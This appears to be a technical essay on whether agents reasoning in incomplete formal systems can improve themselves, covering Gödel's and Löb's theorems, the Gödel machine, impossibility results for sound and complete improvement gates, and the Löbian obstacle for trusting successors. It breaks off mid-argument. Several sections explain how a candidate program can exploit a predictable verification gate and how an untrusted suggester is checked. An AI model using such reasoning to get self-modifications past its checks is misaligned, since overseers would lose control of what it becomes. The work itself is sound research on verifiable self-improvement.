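# Can agents reasoning within incomplete formal systems improve through self-modification?

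## What does it mean for an agent to reason in an incomplete system and to modify itself?

In the theory of rational agents, a self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own program, its axioms or its rule for deciding what to do. Building a second agent to take over the work also counts. Some designs require proof before any change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for instance, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Such an agent has to write its proofs in some formal system, and logicians have known since the early 1930s that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and cannot prove its own consistency. Whether the agent can still improve itself depends on exactly what those limits are and on which of several meanings "improve" has.

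### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. An algorithm can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a finite list of formulas is a proof, meaning that each formula either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules.

The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and a few axioms specify how these behave. PA also has an induction axiom for each formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given formula is one of them.

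A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true sentences, which is a stronger condition. Consistency matters to an agent because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the agent could prove that any action is the best one. A system is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

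Because a machine can check proofs, it can also list theorems by going through all finite sequences of formulas, keeping the ones that are proofs and printing their last lines. A set is computably enumerable when some program can list its members, and computable when some program can decide, for any candidate, whether it belongs. Every computable set is computably enumerable, but the converse fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* works through the standard counterexample, which comes from the halting problem. A program can run all programs side by side and print the name of each one that stops, but no program can decide in every case whether a given program will ever stop. The set of PA's theorems is also computably enumerable but not computable, so an agent that has not yet found a proof of φ has no general way to tell whether one exists.

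### What the theorems of Gödel and Tarski rule out

Kurt Gödel announced the first of his two incompleteness theorems at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it slightly in 1936, proving that if F is a consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then some sentence in the language of F can be neither proved nor disproved in F. The amount needed is small. PA without induction (plus one small axiom) is enough, and so is any system, such as standard set theory, into which one can translate that much. The theory of addition without multiplication is complete, and a program can decide all its questions, but an agent confined to it could not express facts about programs in general, and so could not reason about itself.

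The theorem denies the agent a finished set of axioms. If it adds an undecided sentence as a new axiom, it gets a new formal system with undecided sentences of its own, and the same goes for every further extension that a machine can check. A common misreading takes this to mean that there are truths nobody can ever prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the result concerns provability in one system or another, never provability as such, since any sentence at all is provable in the system that has it as an axiom. (That is a cheap way to get a proof, of course, and says nothing about whether the axiom is true.)

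The theorem also leaves much of arithmetic unaffected. If a program halts, F can prove that it halts, because a record of the run serves as the proof. The simplest truths that F cannot prove are claims that something *never* happens, for any number. Some unprovable truths are natural statements of number theory rather than examples contrived by logicians. Goodstein's theorem, for instance, states that every sequence of numbers of a certain kind eventually reaches zero, and it can be proved in stronger systems but not in PA.

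The second incompleteness theorem concerns Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of F. If F is consistent and contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, then F does not prove Con(F). So an agent that accepts only what F proves will never accept that F is consistent. The theorem gives no reason to doubt F, and it does not stop other systems from proving Con(F). Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers, which PA cannot justify. The loss may also be smaller than it looks. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(F) inside F would not reassure anyone who doubted F.

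The second theorem also shows that a consistent system can be unsound. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom produces no contradiction, even though the new axiom is false. An agent using the resulting system would never contradict itself, but it would accept a false statement about arithmetic.

The agent cannot prove that all its theorems are true, and it cannot even state this directly in its own language. Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic lets a consistent system F prove, for every sentence φ, that True holds of φ if and only if φ. Arithmetical truth is not definable in arithmetic, so F cannot express "everything F proves is true" as a single sentence. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic. Within the language of arithmetic, the agent can still make the claim one sentence at a time,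 stating for each φ that if F proves φ, then φ.

### Sentences and programs that refer to themselves

The piecemeal version needs a way for F to talk about its own proofs. Gödel's device was to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y" becomes a statement about numbers, which a machine can check. "There is an x that codes a proof of φ" is then a sentence of arithmetic too, and the usual shorthand for it is □φ. The box is the provability predicate. Three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits to Martin Löb, capture how it behaves in PA:

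- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- PA proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

"F proves φ" is a fact about F, whereas □φ is a sentence in the language of F, which F may or may not prove. If F proves φ, it also proves □φ. But if F is consistent, it never proves ¬□φ, even when φ has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof in F that φ is unprovable would yield a proof in F of Con(F), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent reasoning in F can therefore never prove, for any sentence, that an unlimited search for a proof in F will fail.

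Self-reference comes in through the diagonal lemma. Take any formula A(x) with one free variable. The lemma states that one can mechanically construct a sentence D for which F proves

D ↔ A(code of D).

The lemma shows only that D is equivalent in truth value to the statement that D has property A, not that the two mean the same thing. The common reading of D as a statement that it has property A itself is therefore convenient but too strong. Gödel's argument needs only the equivalence. If A is "not provable in F", the lemma supplies a sentence G such that F proves G ↔ ¬□G. If F proved G, then by the first of Löb's conditions it would also prove □G, hence ¬G, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, and G is true because it holds exactly when F has no proof of it. (Showing that F does not prove ¬G either requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which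 Rosser avoided by choosing a different sentence.) The second theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside F. F proves that if Con(F) then G, so if F proved Con(F), it would also prove G.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 states that for any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program n that behaves exactly as f(n) does. To construct n, let b(x) be the program that first runs x on the text of x and then runs whatever program comes out. Let k be the program that, given x, outputs f(b(x)), and let n be b(k). When n starts, it runs k on the text of k, which gives f(b(k)). Since b(k) is n, this output is f(n), which n then runs.

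One consequence is that a programmer can write "my own source code" into a program as though the code were already available, and a program that does what was meant will exist. Programs that print their own text are a familiar example. An agent can therefore read its own program without paradox or an endless regress of copies inside copies. The theorem also implies that no mechanical method makes every program behave better, because any proposed improver f leaves some program's behavior unchanged. This has limited bearing on self-improvement, since the theorem compares only what programs compute, not how fast they compute it, and an agent needs to improve only itself, not every program.

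### Reflection and Löb's theorem

The reflection principle expresses the idea that proofs in F can be trusted. It is the schema □φ → φ, for each sentence φ, meaning that if F proves φ, then φ. Anyone who thinks F is sound will accept every instance, but F cannot prove all of them, since the instance where φ is "0 = 1" gives the consistency of F.

Which instances does F prove, then? One might hope for most of them, with a few odd exceptions near the contradiction. Löb's theorem, which he published in 1955 and which follows quickly from the second incompleteness theorem, dashes the hope:

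if F proves □φ → φ, then F already proves φ.

All the theorems of PA are true of the natural numbers. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. An agent reasoning in PA therefore cannot establish in advance that its future proofs will be reliable.

### An agent inside its world

So far "the agent" has been little more than a device for deriving theorems. To modify itself, it must also be a program in the world that its own actions can change. Most formal theories of rational choice leave this out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the omission with two characters in *Embedded Agency*.

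Suppose Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from his button presses to pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, so he is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is the mathematical counterpart of Alexei. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it needs more computing power than any environment it considers.

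Emmy acts in the real world, so she is part of the environment she acts on. She is also smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She has no clean channel for interacting with the rest of it, and her own choice of action is one of the facts about the world that she is trying to predict. Because she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, she can rearrange her own parts. These properties make her an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that for Emmy, building a successor that shares her goals is not deeply different from keeping her own goals stable, since her future self is just another piece of the environment. "Successor" can therefore mean either a new agent she builds or the agent that exists after she modifies herself.

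Embedding is also why the theorems matter here. Alexei can work out what each button does by simulating the game in his head, but Emmy cannot simulate her world, let alone the whole future of a successor more capable than she is. To predict how the successor will act, she has to reason with general statements such as "for every input, this program does no harm". The simplest statements that formal systems can neither prove nor disprove have this form.

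Emmy is a hypothetical program that can inspect and change its own text. She uses a formal system F to describe the world and the programs in it, and she acts on what she derives. A procedure called the gate accepts or rejects each self-modification she proposes. The strictest gate accepts a change only if there is a proof in F that the change is an improvement. A programmer may object that nobody would build such a thing. Demski and Garrabrant answer the same objection to AIXI by saying that theorists study an abstract model to understand something that will also appear in programs people would actually run. That seems fair, as long as we don't assume that a limit on an agent with this strict gate applies to every agent.

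### Four senses of "improve"

**Faster reasoning.** Suppose the agent replaces a routine that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time with the formula n(n + 1)/2. PA proves by induction that the two always agree. The modified agent gets the same answers sooner, but no new sentence becomes provable.

A change can improve an agent by raising its **expected utility**. A utility function scores outcomes, and a policy's expected utility is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a delivery agent always takes the river road, which is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 when it floods, and it floods one day in ten. This policy's expected utility is 9. Switching to the hill road, which is worth 9.5 in any weather, is an improvement, even though the agent doesn't think faster or gain any axioms.

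An agent that reasons in PA can strengthen its system by adding Con(PA) as an axiom. It can then prove Con(PA) and the sentence G, which PA can neither prove nor disprove. Its deliveries may not change if none of them depends on either sentence. A stronger system isn't necessarily better, because adding the negation of Con(PA), which is false, would also have strengthened PA.

**A better decision rule.** Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that it is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. Bob cannot see Alice, but he is good at reasoning about how she decides. If her rule is to pick the best action given what she has seen, she will show a low card, because showing it costs her nothing. Bob will then infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a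 dollar whenever she draws high, or 50 cents on average. If her rule is never to show the card, Bob can only answer one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. With the same beliefs and goals, she does better on average under the second rule, even though it costs her 25 cents when the card is low.

These senses can conflict. A larger set of axioms may slow the search for proofs, and faster reasoning from a false axiom only produces mistakes sooner. Expected utility is the natural common measure, because speed, axioms and rules matter to an agent through the outcomes they help it achieve. But the utility function has to be the one the agent started with, because otherwise the easiest improvement would be to replace it with one that assigns every outcome the highest utility.

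### The question

Let A₀ be an embedded agent with a utility function U and a consistent formal system F strong enough for arithmetic. A₀ also has a gate, which is a program it can run to decide whether to accept a self-modification. Each accepted modification turns the current agent into the next, giving a sequence A₀, A₁, A₂, …, and a later agent may have different axioms, a different decision rule or a different gate. Is there a gate under which each agent does at least as well as the one before it, as measured by U in the actual world, with real gains along the way? If so, does F limit how large those gains can be?

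Whether the agents improve is a separate question from what they can prove, what they know, and whether they stop changing. Aₙ₊₁ can be better than Aₙ even if Aₙ cannot prove this in F before the change. Later agents might learn truths that F does not prove and still act no better. The sequence may also end with an agent that does not want to change, whether or not that agent is a good one.

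## Which improvements can an agent find by proof, and which must it miss?

The Gödel machine is the most detailed design for an agent that requires proof before it modifies itself. Bas Steunebrink, who was trying to build one in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, describes it in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He divides it into two programs that run in parallel. The Solver does whatever useful work the machine is meant to do. The Searcher looks for changes to the machine's software and may rewrite any of it, including the Searcher itself. At first, it may make a change only if it has a proof that the change is beneficial in the long run, according to the machine's original utility function.

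### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber (2003) gives the full construction in *Gödel Machines*. The machine runs for T time steps. At each step, its hardware carries out one elementary operation, which changes the machine's internal state and perhaps its environment. The utility function U is typically the expected sum of rewards from the present step to the last. Every computation uses up some of the remaining steps, so U accounts for the time spent searching for proofs.

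The initial program contains a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm and need not be a good one, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works in a formal system F, whose axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the state from one step to the next;
- the rewards for certain inputs and the costs of computing and acting;
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, for example a set of probability distributions that it might follow;
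- arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings;
- the initial state, including the text of the initial program;
- the utility function.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, the initial program can contain a description of its own text.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, to write proofs. A proof technique can extend a proof only through a few special instructions. One appends an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, so a proof can never contain an invalid step. A more unusual instruction reads part of the machine's current state and adds a theorem recording what that part contained and when. The machine can therefore reason from its sensor data. It can also learn a program's output by running it, which is sometimes faster than deriving the output.

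A proof technique can also store a piece of code called *switchprog*, which is the proposed self-modification. Another instruction then checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. For some time t₁, a target theorem has the form

U(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > U(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0).

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite all of the software. Otherwise, the machine keeps running its present program and searching. When the check finds a target theorem before t₁, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and runs switchprog. Nothing else can set the bit or start switchprog. The theorem must specify a time because checking is slow, and a rewrite that was worth making earlier may no longer be.

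### What the optimality theorem claims

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that F is consistent and can express the utility function. Under these assumptions, if the machine rewrites itself because it has proved a target theorem, then running the switchprog that makes the change now has a higher utility than leaving the machine as it is and letting it look for another switchprog. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal.

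The proof depends on the fact that, when the switchbit is 0, the machine keeps searching and will switch later if it proves that some other rewrite is worth making. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of everything the proof searcher might still find, even if there are infinitely many candidates. If waiting were the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and F would not prove it.

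A rewrite can count as "globally optimal" even though a better program exists, because it only has to beat waiting for a better one. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and finds a rewrite that adds 1 unit of reward a day. Another rewrite would add 3 units a day, but the proof searcher would need 90 more days to find it. Switching now gains at least 100 units, while waiting gains 30 because only 10 days would remain.

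The premise of consistency is also too weak if "utility" means utility in the actual world. Take the delivery agent from the previous section, for which the hill road is worth 9.5 in any weather and the river road is worth 10 when dry and 0 when flooded. Suppose it uses the hill road, and one of its axioms is that the river never floods. This axiom contradicts nothing else the agent accepts, so its system is consistent. The agent can prove that switching to the river road raises its utility from 9.5 to 10. But the river floods one day in ten, so the switch lowers its utility to 9. With consistency alone, the change is optimal only according to F. The theorem requires F to be sound, at least about target theorems, and that requires true axioms about the hardware and the environment.

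Schmidhuber (2009) argues in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that the machine is protected against later rewrites that would undo an earlier improvement, because the utility of switching takes into account everything that follows, including later rewrites. If a change would open the way to a disastrous successor, its utility would be low and F would not prove the target theorem. For the same reason, the machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful by the present one. Counting the effects of later rewrites makes the proofs harder to find, though, because the machine may have to show that it can trust whatever its successor proves.

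### A rewrite that the machine can prove is better

Some useful rewrites avoid that difficulty. Suppose the machine answers requests and earns 1 unit of reward for each answer. Its input port takes 40 steps to deliver a request, so no program can answer more than one request every 40 steps. The Solver has its own processor and works out each answer while the request is coming in. Before sending the answer, it runs a 60-step loop whose result no other instruction uses, so each request takes 100 steps. The machine has 1,000,000 steps left.

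The proof searcher considers a switchprog that deletes the loop and also deletes the proof searcher. (Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine in a simple enough environment may well do the latter.) The proof that this is an improvement could go as follows:

1. The loop always ends after 60 steps and changes only a memory cell that nothing else reads. By induction on the number of requests, the new program sends the same answers as the old one.
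2. The switch takes 1,000 steps. In the remaining 999,000 steps the new program answers 24,975 requests.
3. If the machine does not switch, it must write a new proof before it can make any other change. The proof searcher starts each proof from a blank page, and suppose the machine can show that a proof of a target theorem takes at least 10,000 steps to write. During that time the old Solver answers 100 requests. In the 990,000 steps after that, no program can answer more than 24,750. Waiting therefore yields at most 24,850 answers.

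The target theorem follows because 24,975 is more than 24,850. The machine has shown that the switch beats every alternative it could find later, without examining any of them. Because the new program will never modify itself, the proof need not cover a successor's reasoning.

Incompleteness does not prevent the proof, because every claim in it is about what known programs do within a million steps, and F can settle such claims by going through the steps or, more briefly, by induction. The machine doesn't have to calculate the two utilities exactly if it can prove which is greater. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, which clearly saves more time over a long life than the change takes. In another, a machine with a life of 100 years proves that it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware.

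### Why nobody has built a full version

One obstacle is the time it takes to find the first proof. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which shrinks as the technique gets longer. In phase i of the search, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, each for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. If some technique would find a proof in f steps when run alone, the whole search finds one in roughly f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, so Schmidhuber calls the search optimal up to a constant. But if techniques are built from 16 equally likely instructions, a technique 50 instructions long has probability 16⁻⁵⁰, which makes that constant about 10⁶⁰. The machine can rewrite its proof searcher to be faster, but the original searcher must first find the proof that justifies the rewrite.

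Another obstacle is giving a running machine a description of itself. In 2013 Steunebrink considered one part of this solved, since his system, Sleight, gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect and modify itself on an ordinary desktop computer. He was still working on how to encode the system's own rules of operation in a program that the system runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work on code that is running during the proof, contains the prover itself and has limited resources.

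Better theorem provers would help, but they cannot supply the axioms about the environment. Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by including the axioms of probability theory, and he notes that machine learning researchers prove theorems about random environments all the time. But those theorems begin with assumptions about the environment, and for most real tasks nobody can write down assumptions that are both true and strong enough to imply that a particular change will help. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about learning systems, whose designers judge them by noisy observations. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), builders of practical self-improving systems have given up the Gödel machine's guarantees and rely on statistical estimates and benchmark results.

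### No gate is both sound and complete

All of these obstacles could in principle yield to more computing power and more knowledge. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, look for limits that would remain. They represent agents as programs and give each program p a score J(p), which stands for how well it really performs. J may be uncomputable. A gate is a program V that takes the current agent p and a candidate q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q. They define two properties that one would like a gate to have:

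- V is sound if, whenever it accepts q as a replacement for p, J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if, whenever J(q) > J(p), it accepts q.

(A gate's completeness is unrelated to the completeness of a formal system.) Soundness or completeness alone is easy to get, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Theorem 1 shows that no gate has both, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when run on input 0, and let J(p) be 0 otherwise. Suppose a gate V is both sound and complete for this score. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let q be the program that does the following on input 0:

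- run V on the pair (p, q);
- if V accepts, output 0;
- if V rejects, output 1.

By the recursion theorem, q can obtain its own text and run V on it. Since V always halts, q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0, which is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, which is better than p, so V is not complete. Therefore V cannot be both sound and complete.

Moser and colleagues point out that the proof works for any score that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some program scores higher than another. Average reward over a fixed period and the success rate on a set of tasks both qualify, but a score that takes running time into account doesn't. The machine in the earlier example gives the same answers with and without its useless loop, so deleting the loop doesn't improve a score based only on inputs and outputs.

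Suppose a gate V searches all proofs in F of up to N symbols and accepts q if one of them proves J(q) > J(p), and suppose q is built from V. If V found such a proof, q would output 0. F could also prove this from the record of the run, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, V rejects q, and q outputs 1. The record of that run gives a proof in F that q is better than p, but V misses this improvement because the proof is longer than N symbols. A gate with a large enough limit would accept q but fail in the same way on a new candidate built from its own code.

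### Searching, randomizing and hiding the gate

A correct verdict on every candidate may be too much to ask, but an agent could make do with a procedure that finds one improvement whenever one exists. Theorem 2 deals with this easier task. A program E lists proposals for replacing p, one after another. A search procedure S reads p and the code of E, always halts, and either returns one of the proposals or reports that it found none. S is sound if every proposal it returns is better than p, and weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

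No search procedure is both for every possible E. Let p again be a program that outputs 0. Moser and colleagues build an E whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all p. The program q runs S on p and the code of E, then outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise. If S returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If S returns p, that is no improvement either, since p is not better than itself. If S reports that it found nothing, q outputs 1 and S has missed an improvement. Access to the code of E does not help S, because q's output depends on the result S gives when run on that code.

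Their Proposition 1 shows that randomness would not help, even if it kept candidates from computing the gate's verdict in advance. Suppose a gate tosses coins, accepts real improvements with probability at least 2/3, accepts everything else with probability at most 1/3, and halts however the coins fall. For any given pair of programs, there must be a limit on how many coins it can toss, because otherwise some endless sequence of tosses would keep it running forever. An ordinary program could therefore check every possible sequence, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

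Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. A proposer might also learn to predict the gate's verdicts from the candidates the gate has accepted and rejected. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that computes its verdict. They also do not show that a person would judge better.

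### What limits on time and proposals restore

Theorem 3 recovers both guarantees by changing the score and limiting the list of proposals. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The search procedure considers only the first B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps for generating each one. It runs the current agent and then each proposal in turn for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current agent. The procedure always halts because every stage has a limit, and any proposal it returns is better by J_T. If the first B proposals are all generated in time and at least one is better, the procedure returns a better one. Theorems 1 to 3 also have computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean 4.

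The trick from Theorem 2 no longer works because q would have to run the search procedure inside itself. The search procedure runs candidates for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps. A candidate that waits for the procedure's result runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between agents and can grow by any rule that the procedure can compute in advance from p and the code of E.

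J_T also rises with some gains in speed that leave J unchanged. With T = 50, a program that answers after 40 steps scores 1, but the same program with a useless 60-step loop before its answer scores 0. However, the guarantees apply to J_T, not J. Moser and colleagues show that a series of accepted updates can raise a time-limited score in every round while the true score falls.

Checking every case can also take impossibly long. For an agent that interacts with an environment, Moser and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 3 that requires, among other things, a finite number of possible observations and a limit on how long the agent runs. The gate calculates the expected reward by going through every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each of 100 steps, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰ histories. A short proof by induction can cover more cases than any computer could check one by one.

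### What a proof-checking gate must miss

Another design keeps the original score J and requires only that the gate be sound. The gate accepts a proposal q only if it comes with a correct proof in F that J(q) > J(p). Checking a finite proof always ends, and if F is sound, so is the gate. Moser and colleagues treat the Gödel machine as the standard example of this design. They show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, however long it allows the proofs to be.

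The argument compares two sets of pairs (p, q). One contains the pairs for which F has a proof that the gate would accept. This set is computably enumerable, because a program can go through all the proofs in F and print each pair for which it finds such a proof.

The other set contains all the pairs in which q really is better than p, and no program can list it. Suppose one could. Then we could fix a q that outputs 1, and the pairs containing it would give us a list of all programs p with J(p) = 0. We can also list the programs with J(p) = 1 by running all programs side by side and noting which ones output 1. With both lists, we could compute J for any program by waiting to see which list it appears on. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

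Since the gate is sound, every pair it accepts is a real improvement. If it missed only finitely many, we could add those to the list of accepted pairs to get a list of all real improvements. No such list exists, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

In one of the missed pairs, p searches through the proofs of F for a contradiction and outputs 1 if it finds one, while q outputs 1 immediately. If F is consistent, p runs forever, so J(p) = 0 and q is a real improvement. But a proof in F that q is better than p would also prove that p never finds a contradiction, and by the second incompleteness theorem a consistent F cannot prove that. The gate can verify that q succeeds, but it misses the improvement because F cannot prove that p fails.

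Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine accepts any change it can prove will not make things worse. This removes the gap for the score J. If q outputs 1, F can prove J(q) ≥ J(p) without using any facts about p, so the gate can accept every real improvement, along with some changes that make no difference.

The gap returns with a slightly richer score. Suppose a program scores 0 if it ever does harm, 1 if it does nothing, and 2 if it does useful work and never does harm. To replace a program that does nothing with one that does useful work, even the relaxed gate needs a proof that the new program will never do harm. No program can list all the harmless programs that do useful work, so this gate also misses infinitely many improvements.

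Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that in some artificial environments it will never prove a target theorem. He adds that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This would be right if people also required a proof in F before changing anything, but they often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it, or because they trust an assumption that F lacks.

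### How much the worst case matters

One objection to Theorem 1 is that it adds little to Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program q, whether the function q computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does. Once p is fixed, scoring higher than p is a property of this kind, so Rice's theorem already rules out a gate that is both sound and complete. The result also covers only the worst case, since every gate fails on some candidate, but an agent might never meet such a candidate.

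Moser and colleagues agree that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement and that the mathematical tools are old. They also state that their results do not rule out self-improvement, or useful gates in restricted settings. They defend the work by arguing that their proof constructs a candidate that exploits the gate, that Theorem 2 covers a task Rice's theorem does not address, and that Theorem 3 shows how to recover the guarantees. The first argument is the weakest, because a well-known short proof of Rice's theorem uses the recursion theorem to build much the same program. The second is stronger, because finding one improvement looks easier than judging every candidate, and it was not obvious that reading the proposer's code would be no help.

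The worst case is more worrying when the proposer can predict the gate, because the bad candidates in Theorems 1 and 2 work by running the gate or search procedure and doing the opposite of what it predicts. A source that knows nothing about the gate and gets no feedback from it can't use this construction. However, a proof-checking gate misses some improvements even if nobody is trying to exploit it. The theorem doesn't show how many of these would be useful to a real agent, and the example in which p searches for a contradiction is clearly artificial.

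Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a Gödel machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This holds if the machine's axioms specify when it will stop running and describe its environment completely. F can then prove the answer to any question about what a program will do before that time, although finding the proof may take longer than the machine has left. The reply does not help an agent that needs assurance about a successor with no fixed end.

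A sound gate can also miss infinitely many improvements and still accept infinitely many others. Suppose an agent answers questions from a table, gains utility for each correct answer, and has one more correct entry in each new version. F can prove that every version answers more questions correctly than the one before, so incompleteness never stops the sequence. It is harder when each version must also choose the next one by proof, because the agent then has to know that its successor's proofs will lead to good choices.

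## Why can the agent not simply trust a successor that reasons as it does?

An agent that acts on the theorems of its formal system F cannot simply trust a successor that does the same if it must approve the successor by proof. It would have to prove in F that what F proves is true, at least about the successor's actions, and Löb's theorem prevents this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on "tiling" agents, which approve successors much like themselves. They refined the work at two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

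### A proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose F proves □φ → φ. To show that F then proves φ itself, apply the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L for which F proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

L is equivalent to the claim that if F proves L, then φ. F can now prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). F has proved line 1, and whenever F proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.
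3. □L → □(□L → φ). F proves that if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). The same rule applies to the implication inside the last box of line 3.
5. □L → □□L. F proves that if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable.
6. □L → □φ. This combines lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
8. □L → φ. This combines lines 6 and 7.
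9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so L follows.
10. □L. F has just proved L, so it proves that L is provable.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ and show that a proof of L could always be turned into a proof of φ. Only line 7 goes from "φ has a proof" to φ, and adding it makes L, and therefore φ, provable. If φ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because an implication holds whenever its second half does.

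### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* gives a small model that shows where an agent needs a step like line 7. The agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of F but never has to calculate its values.

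The agent has a fallback policy, which specifies a default action for each observation. It also has a suggester, an intelligent program that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester reads o and either reports failure or returns an action a with a proof in F that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the fallback action. The fallback could be "do nothing", which won't solve any important problem but is unlikely to destroy the world. The designers hope the suggester will find a better action.

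Anyone who believes that F is sound can see that this design does at least as well as its fallback policy, because the agent departs from the fallback action only when F proves that another action is at least as good. The Gödel machine has nearly the same design, and its fallback is to run the present machine for longer.

Self-modification needs no special treatment in the model, because an action can include changing the agent's program. Suppose the delivery agent's fallback is the hill road, worth 9.5, while the river road is worth 10 when dry and 0 in a flood. The suggester proposes a free upgrade that would let the agent read a flood gauge every morning. After the upgrade, a new suggester could propose either road with a proof, which a verifier would check in some system F′. The fallback would still be the hill road.

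To accept the upgrade, the agent needs a proof in F that the upgrade is worth at least 9.5 a day. Fallenstein and Soares's argument, applied to this case, has three parts:

- The value of the upgrade is the average value of what the successor does on each gauge reading, weighted by the probability of the reading. (In the full model there is also a term for the chance that the successor breaks down and never gets to choose.)
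- If the successor took the hill road on every reading, this average would be 9.5.
- On every reading, the road that the successor actually takes is at least as good as the hill road.

The agent can prove the first two from its description of the roads and the gauge. For the last, it can read the successor's code and prove that, on every reading, either the successor takes the hill road or F′ proves that its chosen road is at least as good. It then needs to remove the words "F′ proves that". Write φ(r, a) for "on reading r, road a is at least as good as the hill road", and □′ for provability in F′. The missing premise is

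for every reading r and road a, □′φ(r, a) → φ(r, a).

This is the reflection principle for F′, limited to the sentences on which the successor acts.

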